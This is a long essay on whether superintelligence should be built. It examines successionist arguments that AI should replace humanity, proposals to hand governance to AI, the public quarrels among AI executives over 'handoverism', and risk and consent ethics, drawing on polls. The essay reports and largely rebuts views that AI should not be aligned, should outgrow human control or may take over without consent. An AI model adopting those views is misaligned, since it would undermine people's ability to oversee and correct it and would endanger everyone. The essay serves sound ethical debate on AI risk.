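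The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in a 1988 book, in which he called intelligent machines our "mind children". He expected them to outgrow people, and thought people should help them do so and then step aside.

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a gathering of successionists in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The guests also disagreed somewhat among themselves. Some hoped to merge with machines, while a researcher from a major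 AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived.

### Is it the next step in evolution?

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons:

1. Nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
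3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should be proud of this. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing intelligent beings.

Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that succession will happen at some point. That wouldn't make it good or mean that it should happen this century, just as the fact that everyone will die one day doesn't make it acceptable to kill anyone.

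Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not they are wiser or happier, so evolution gives us no reason to accept AI replacing humanity. Sutton suggested that people might be like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were mostly our relatives rather than our ancestors, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. If our ancestors helped to wipe them out, their disappearance is a poor model to follow.

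Sutton also said that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and that most people have never had much control over governments or nuclear weapons. These are reasons to be open to change, but not to accept a change that could make things far worse. Patel answered that Russians who wanted to get rid of the tsar should have asked what would replace him before they supported a revolution. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but thought they shouldn't feel entitled to control it just because they were here first.

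### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. The term likens that preference to racism. If skin colour doesn't make a person's suffering matter less, it is hard to see why being made of silicon would. Sutton made a similar point when he told David A. Price, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the remark from Price's Wall Street Journal essay.

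This is a good argument for giving conscious AIs rights, but not for letting them replace people, because two people's lives can matter equally without either being entitled to kill the other.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than us, and they have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander expects even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and points out that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

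Faggella could reply that the stakes are cosmic. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks people shouldn't insist on remaining the torch if AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences more blissful than any human's. But the same reasoning would allow a government to kill its citizens if it could replace them with happier ones.

Samuel objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too, so this doesn't refute Faggella, but it does mean he can't settle a conflict between them and us by appealing to cosmic value.

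### Could AIs have better lives?

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

Shiller's argument starts from the fact that today's choices affect who will be born, so ruining the climate of future generations for a small gain now wouldn't make any particular future person worse off. Most people still think that choice is wrong, and Shiller argues that the reason must be that it leads to a future with lower well-being. If so, people also have a reason to make a small sacrifice for a future with much higher well-being.

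Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings might use them to live much better lives than humans do. Shiller concludes that the "good and decent thing" would then be to create artificial children instead of human ones and let humanity die out.

One objection is that perfect lives would lack depth, because overcoming difficulties is part of what makes life worthwhile. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings limitations and obstacles too. That seems right, but the argument is weaker where it assumes that people and machines must compete for resources, because they may not need to. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a machine civilisation that could use the rest could leave the planet to people and give up almost no energy.

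A strict successionist might answer that even this tiny share could support billions of better lives. But that would mean humanity has to disappear so that an enormous civilisation can become very slightly larger.

Shiller also rules out force and suicide, and says people should remain free to have children. Humanity would end only because each generation chose to have fewer children. These conditions exclude a superintelligence that kills people. They also make extinction unlikely, because humanity would continue if even a small community kept having children.

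### Would the successors be conscious?

An AI civilisation might produce great science without having any experiences. Nobody would then enjoy its achievements, and successionists would have given up humanity for nothing.

Shiller assumes that machines could be conscious but sketches a defence of this assumption. If artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, a machine built from them should behave as people do. We already attribute experiences to animals because their behaviour somewhat resembles ours and results from similar brain processes. By the same reasoning, we should attribute experiences to such a machine.

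This defence works best for a close copy of a brain. Today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they could describe feelings convincingly even if they had none. Alexander mentions that consciousness may come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, in which case an AI able to outcompete people would have it, or it may occur in only a few kinds of system. Nobody knows which is true, and even a conscious AI could have a miserable life.

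Yudkowsky and Soares share the successionists' concern for other minds. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like our own. They also want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they reject replacement because they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone and then create nothing of value.

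Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that replaced humanity might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that turns galaxies into elaborate puppet shows with no audience. It might also prevent any other civilisation from arising. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance": people who want a diverse future can't hand it to a mind that would eliminate diversity.

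Their prediction depends on the claim that companies can't yet give an AI the goals they intend. But successionists need an AI that has good experiences and goes on to create more good lives, and escaping its makers' control doesn't make an AI likely to do that.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing AI civilisation would be ten times as valuable as a human future, but that an AI that took over now would have only a 5% chance of creating one and would otherwise create nothing of value. The expected value of replacement would then be 10 × 0.05, or half the value of the human future, even before counting the wrong of killing everyone.

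Successionists could answer that the AI civilisation might be a thousand times as valuable as a human future, so even a 5% chance of creating it would be worth fifty human futures. But if people could raise that chance to 50% by first learning how to create such a civilisation, waiting would be worth five hundred. A more valuable AI civilisation therefore strengthens the case for replacing humanity eventually, but also makes it more important not to do it badly. Successionists who count minds that don't yet exist should care very little about a delay of a few decades.

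### Is controlling an AI like controlling a child?

A successionist might reply that people would use the delay to make AI obedient, and therefore a worse successor. The successionists Samuel met think it is wrong even to align AI with human values, because AIs could become morally better than us. Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

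Most parents would be horrified by such a button. But as Patel pointed out, they do try to raise honest and considerate children, without planning their children's whole lives. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel didn't think there were, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. An AI also gets its first values from its training whether or not the developers choose them carefully, so leaving them to chance doesn't make it any freer.

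Alignment needn't mean imposing today's opinions forever, either. Yudkowsky and Soares call a civilisation permanently locked into twenty-first-century values "outright dystopian".

### Could people accept non-human descendants?

The comparison with children is more persuasive when it concerns who can count as a descendant. Parents love adopted children who share none of their recent ancestry, and many people feel that students or readers carry on part of their work. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die.

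The AI researcher at Faggella's symposium went further, arguing that the human spirit would live on because AI systems have learned from human writing. This argument is weak because a library also preserves human writing, and few people would say that humanity lived on in a world with libraries but no people.

Alexander would want a successor to meet stricter conditions:

- It should be conscious.
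- It should consist of many distinct individuals.
- It should care about things like art, science and philosophy.
- It should not replace people by force.

Any AI would want to understand physics, since that helps with almost any goal. It is less certain that an AI would care about music, which may be an accidental product of how human brains work. Alexander doesn't expect AI to meet all these conditions by default. He thinks creating a successor people could be proud of takes the same work as creating one they could trust.

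Sutton's prediction also allows that people might merge with AI instead of losing to it. Alexander doubts this, because people have never merged with their cars or laptops, and a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Merged humans might have a similarly brief advantage.

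Still, humanity could change a great deal without a catastrophe. People and AIs might live together peacefully for centuries while some people gradually alter themselves, and their descendants might have little in common with us. This differs from sudden displacement because nobody is killed, and each generation can see what it is choosing and refuse the next step. The ability to refuse is an imperfect safeguard, since a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere nobody would have chosen, and people's approval means less if AI systems have shaped their opinions.

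Sutton himself told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking "is it so bad?" about a future in which AIs take over and kill everyone. If successionists take consent seriously, most of their arguments support creating AIs with good lives alongside humans, but don't justify building a superintelligence that might kill people who never agreed to die.

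### Should people hand decisions to AI by choice?

A milder proposal is that people should survive but let AI decide humanity's future. The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls this "handoverism" in *Handing over humanity* (2026). An employee of a leading AI company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought AI rule was better than everyone dying.

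Others actively support handing control to AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would keep thinking about morality and revising their values. In a recent essay quoted by Teslo, Alexander says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

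Supporters often compare this to self-driving cars. If the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The same could be true of diagnosing diseases or preventing disasters.

But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Much of politics is about choosing goals, such as how much freedom to give up for security, and no safety record can show that an AI has chosen the right ones. When governments let independent central banks set interest rates, legislators still give the banks their goals and can change the law if they dislike the results. If a superintelligence ran society, people might be unable to judge its decisions or take back power.

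The case for a handover also depends on people being able to confirm that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could do that, and when most of humanity would get to agree. Even supporters of a handover therefore have reason to oppose building superintelligence before there is a reliable way to check its goals.

### The dispute of November 2026

Executives began to argue about this in public in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard in October on a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The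 Silent Consensus*, on 18 November.

Four days later, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang of Meta posted the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang found it hard to imagine that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or an AI a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. But he called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

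Together, these claims suggest that companies should limit how far AI can improve itself. Wang asked more vaguely for "meaningfully different actions" from the industry's "default path" (IANS, *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta was on that path. Lichtenberg reports that, after a backlash, Wang said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to serving customers instead of self-improving AI. Both could slow AI development, but neither limits how capable AI may become.

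*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Amodei, who said in February that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

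Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its story.

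The charge that Amodei wants people to surrender their free will is unfair to his record. Mills's own article quotes him expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though AI might decide better. Still, his distinction is less clear than he suggests. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". This is only one of the options he considers, and he adds that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

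Giving AI tasks can also give it power. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September. An AI that writes most of the code for its successors may influence their goals. Amodei recognises this danger and says companies may need to slow or limit AI's role in building more powerful AI so that people can supervise it properly.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has disavowed handing control to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's sincerity and argues that other leaders at Anthropic have supported handover much more explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but thinks that none of the companies has a workable way to build superintelligence and keep people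 in control. He thinks every alternative to handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

He may be wrong, since researchers could still find a way for people to supervise systems much more capable than themselves. But executives who promise both superintelligence and human control should explain how people would keep that control. Until they can, anyone who rejects a handover has a reason not to build superintelligence.

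## May some people expose everyone to this risk?

Even if building superintelligence would do more good than harm in expectation, after counting the chance that it kills everyone, it doesn't follow that a company or a government may build it. A surgeon, for example, may not take a kidney from an unwilling stranger to save a dying patient, even though this would probably do more good than harm, since most people live well with one kidney.

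Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but risky surgery is acceptable because the patient agrees to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this rule gives a single patient without expertise a veto, even against many others. A patient may refuse an operation that would almost certainly help. Choosing a gamble for other people therefore needs more justification than choosing it for oneself, even if the odds are identical.

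### Asking the passengers

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a hypothetical taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, who asks before risking four lives, Altman would be risking eight billion without asking, and nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

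The example makes refusal too easy, because superintelligence might offer people centuries of life, which is worth far more than five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. It is no longer obvious what the passengers should say, but the driver should still ask them.

The fact that nobody died when OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a similar case, in which an engineer sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The engineer acted wrongly even though the bridge holds.

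Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter, such as the minute chance that crossing a street sets off a chain of events ending in a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

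In the paper, Häggström asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't ask for each person's informed consent in the medical sense, because if everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affects the whole world, and technological progress would end. In *Full speed ahead!*, he goes further and says it is reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

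This answers the objection that unanimous consent would forbid nearly everything, but Hansson argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Under majority rule, three billion people could oppose the risk and still be exposed to it.

The best defence of a vote is that everyone must live with the same outcome, whether or not superintelligence is built. For such a decision, a vote treats people more equally than letting a few executives decide. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company does, but only on behalf of its own voters. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even a clear American majority couldn't consent for the rest. There is no world electorate, and the nearest practical substitute for a global vote is probably an agreement among governments.

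### When does a risk wrong someone?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before we may impose it. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive, because every driver might kill a pedestrian. The obvious solution is to permit risks below some probability, but Nozick saw a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on risk. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since they recognise no minimum size of harm, they have no obvious basis for choosing a minimum probability.

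Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when something overrides it. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a factory's neighbours could then bear all the danger while other people took the profits. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey.

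Hansson's solution is to judge the whole system of risks. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive. People who live near one factory may use the products of another factory far away. Hansson concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Without the word "equitable", this condition would allow a system that gave one class nearly all the benefits and another nearly all the danger, as long as the second class was slightly better off than with no society at all.

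The race to superintelligence doesn't meet this standard at present. Drivers accept the same kind of danger that they impose on others, but a farmer in Peru can't expose an AI company to anything comparable. The benefits might make up for this if everyone were sure of a fair share, but no company can credibly guarantee one. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, 2025) distinguishes between the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. It calls a relationship "domination" when some people's decisions harm others who had no say. AI companies' leaders and investors are in all three groups, while most of humanity can be sure only of being in the third.

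Hansson's standard doesn't rule out superintelligence forever. A project with a very low risk, public oversight and a binding agreement to share the benefits could meet it.

### What if everyone stands to gain?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an action is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of someone who must choose between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. On Scanlon's view, that person should save Ann, however many others would get a headache.

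Johann Frick, another philosopher in this tradition, has developed a version that makes gambles much easier to justify, so even a risk of killing everyone might be justifiable. In his main example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

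About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine. Someone who judges by the final outcome will choose the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick instead judges by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child, so doctors should use it. The doctors can tell each family that, given what they knew, they did what was best for the family's child.

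Someone launching a superintelligence might say the same to all of humanity. If it has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone centuries of good life, nearly everybody's life expectancy rises. This is a serious argument, because it doesn't sacrifice anyone for the greater good.

Rüger objects that Frick's approach permits too much when nobody knows who will be harmed. In Rüger's example, a villain will either shoot one of 26 hostages dead or disfigure the other 25, which would lower their quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows that Zeta is the hostage who would die, Scanlon's principle protects her. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected quality of life is slightly higher with the shooting (9.62) than with the disfigurement (9.52), so Frick's approach allows the killing. Rüger sees no reason why hiding Zeta's identity should make her death acceptable.

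This objection is weaker against a gamble in which everyone lives or everyone dies, because there is no hidden Zeta. It is stronger if success would leave some people out, since a launch could then improve everybody's prospects only because nobody yet knew who would be excluded.

A better objection is that Frick's patients are children. Doctors often have to decide what is best for children and unconscious patients, but they can ask a patient who is a competent adult, and may not operate if that patient refuses. Most of the people a superintelligence would endanger are adults who can understand the choice.

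Adults also differ in how much risk they will take. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (Scharding, 2021) argues that approaches like Frick's ignore this, and that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk these approaches allow. A cautious person can reasonably turn down a 10% chance of death in return for a much longer life. But if any amount of caution counted as reasonable, everyone would again have a veto. Some refusals are therefore unreasonable, such as refusing a one-in-a-billion risk in exchange for a cure for cancer. It is plainly reasonable, though, to refuse a one-in-ten risk of everyone's death.

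Whether people can reasonably reject a risk also depends on the alternative. In the vaccine case, the virus will kill every child if the doctors do nothing. But if humanity waits a few years for a safer superintelligence, most people alive today will live to benefit from it. They could reasonably reject a launch now, even one that improved their prospects, because waiting would improve them more.

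### Don't people impose risks every day?

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer Nicholas Decker thinks people who oppose the gamble on moral grounds are hypocrites, because they drive to work though they may run somebody over, and talk to people they may infect with flu. He argues that risking others' deaths can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who starts debating which probabilities are acceptable has already agreed to judge actions by their consequences.

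The first point is correct, but the second doesn't follow. Someone can believe in a right not to be endangered and still think that its force depends on the size of the danger. They can, for example, object more strongly to firing a gun in a crowded street than in an empty field. Nozick's difficulty does support Decker, since a theory of rights can't say exactly how much risk is permissible, but it doesn't need an exact threshold to rule out a 10% risk.

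Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a tolerable risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. Official standards are in the same region or stricter:

| Hazard | Standard |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plants in the United States | Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
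| Large airliners | Each failure that could destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight |
| Industrial hazards in Britain | A member of the public should face a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year |

The first is a safety goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, the second is guidance from American and European aviation regulators, and the third is the highest risk that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers tolerable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said he puts the risk of extinction over a decade above 10%. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the British limit and about 20,000 times the American nuclear goal.

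The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a nuclear plant gives its neighbours electricity they could get in other ways, while superintelligence might save their lives. Strict limits can also lead to deaths. Rules that made nuclear power expensive may have kept coal plants running, and coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do.

Medicine is a better comparison because regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefits instead of setting one limit. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after it led to a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Regulators allow far more dangerous chemotherapy drugs because untreated cancer is usually deadlier. This supports Bostrom's view that a large enough benefit can justify a large risk. But the chemotherapy patient is already gravely ill, has seen the results of trials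 and can say no.

Developers of superintelligence couldn't offer comparable evidence. Hansson notes that even for ordinary hazards, the risks people consider acceptable are 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the smallest that scientists can detect. Toxicologists can compensate by setting limits far below the lowest dose known to do harm. Developers have no obvious way to set a similar margin on a superintelligence's capabilities and still get the benefits. Häggström argues that they should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, as aircraft manufacturers and drug companies already must.

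Extinction also differs from a traffic accident in ways that a probability doesn't capture. A society that accepts many small risks can predict roughly how many people will die, improve its rules and compensate the victims' families. Hansson observes that averaging over many cases fails for catastrophes such as nuclear war, because there is no long run in which good and bad luck even out. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Applied strictly, that principle would forbid many ordinary activities that could kill someone, since nobody can repair a death. It is more plausible as a reason to demand much stronger justification for risking an outcome that would leave no survivors to make amends.

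People also have some choice about ordinary risks that they wouldn't have about a superintelligence, because nobody could move away from it. They can avoid flying or move away from a reactor, although a pedestrian can't entirely avoid cars.

### Who asked the sick?

A ban would also affect people without their consent. Someone with a fatal disease might die because others voted to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. That is a fair reply to people who claim to speak for the sick, but nobody has asked the sick whether they are willing to die waiting for a cure either.

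Scanlon's approach makes this objection stronger than it first appears. Suppose a launch now has a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would cut this to 1%. Waiting raises a healthy 20-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch from 90% to about 98%. It lowers the same chance from 90% to about 10% for a 90-year-old who has a 10% chance of surviving the wait. The older person loses ten times as much from the delay as the younger one loses from an immediate launch. If only the largest individual complaint counts, the 90-year-old's prevails, however many young people there are.

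The usual reply is that the two complaints differ in kind, because a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a delay leaves people to die of diseases that nobody gave them. A hospital would not be allowed to save a ward of dying patients with an experiment that has a 10% chance of releasing a deadly virus into the city. Since 2018, American law has let people with life-threatening illnesses try some drugs that regulators haven't approved, which lets them risk their own lives but not other people's.

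This reply is convincing when the danger to others is large, but it weakens as the danger shrinks, because a ban uses the law to stop people who are trying to help, which goes further than withholding help. If superintelligence had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, making the sick wait would be very hard to justify. International law doesn't settle the matter either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the right to life in deciding what governments must do about existential risk from AI, but also accepts that using AI to protect health can advance human rights.

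By Hansson's standard, people who have to wait for the sake of everyone else's safety should get something in return. A government that banned superintelligence would owe them a much larger effort to cure their diseases by other means.

### What do people say when asked?

Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. The best-known poll on superintelligence suggests otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults want superhuman AI never to be built, or not to be built until it is proven safe and controllable.

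The pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The 64% includes 30% who said nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

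The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the wording deserves scrutiny. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks", but it also told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. While 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad one.

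Other polls found similar results. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters, 63% wanted regulation that would actively prevent superintelligence (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64% figure, though one of them, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute. In Britain, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

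In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about a more ordinary case, an AI proven to read medical scans more accurately than a person. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted a human involved as well. This is only weak evidence of their views on extinction risk, but it suggests people may want human involvement even when a machine performs better.

Americans and Britons make up only about 5% of humanity. People in poorer countries have more to gain from better medicine and might accept more risk, so these polls can't establish what the world wants. Answering a pollster also isn't the same as voting after a public debate. But the people who want to take the gamble are the ones who need consent, and they don't have it. The polls fit a conditional ban better than a permanent one, because a convincing demonstration of safety could win over many who now say no.

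The people making the decision seem to differ from the public. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, although this group must have been small. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism and that their moral beliefs are far from representative. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents ranked the companies building it fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

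But 58% of the same respondents thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% thought competing with other countries was. Some people who would refuse the gamble if everyone refused might therefore accept it if they thought another country would take it anyway.

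## If one country or company abstains, will another build it anyway?

People who say that someone else would build superintelligence anyway may be making any of three arguments:

1. Superintelligence is inevitable, so it makes no difference whether a government permits it.
2. If a responsible country or company abstains, someone worse will build it.
3. Everyone will be safer if a careful builder is in the lead.

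Amodei has come close to making all three. In January 2026 he called humanity's encounter with powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Quartz). He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may mean leaving it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also helped found Anthropic on the idea that one careful company could make the whole industry safer.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

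*On Inevitability* (2026) rejects the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, but explains its appeal. As early as 1863, the writer Samuel Butler noticed that machines were improving faster than people. In the past five years, AI has gone from barely being able to write a coherent sentence to carrying out cyberattacks by itself.

Inevitability alone is a poor reason to permit superintelligence. If it will arrive whatever governments do, neither permitting nor banning it changes whether it arrives, though a ban would impose burdens. Even if superintelligence is bound to arrive by 2100, it needn't arrive by 2030, and seventy more years of safety research might make it much less dangerous.

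Superintelligence may not be inevitable, either. The largest models need huge data centres full of chips that few companies can make, so a government can find the people building them and stop them. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

Some feasible technologies have spread far more slowly than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Neither example is a close parallel, since human cloning offers no military advantage and several countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons got them. But they show that people can hold a technology back for decades.

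*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" by people who profit from it. Predictions that AGI is near attract investors and researchers, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. This brings AGI closer, so the predictions help to make themselves true. Talk of an arms race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. O'Sullivan thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

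A claim isn't false just because somebody profits from it. O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that every later prediction will fail. And the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, so they don't use talk of danger only to go faster. But O'Sullivan is right that companies choose to pursue superintelligence, so an executive who says it is coming whether people like it or not is partly describing their own plans.

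### Would someone worse build it?

In American politics, people who make this argument usually warn that China would build superintelligence if America didn't. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China". Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins".

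This is a better argument than inevitability because it gives a reason to build. It depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead and how much more dangerous its superintelligence would be. Let r again be the risk of extinction if we build now, and s the lower risk if everyone waits. Let r′ be the risk if the rival builds, and q the probability that it does so while we wait. Building now is safer than waiting only if

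q > (r − s)/(r′ − s).

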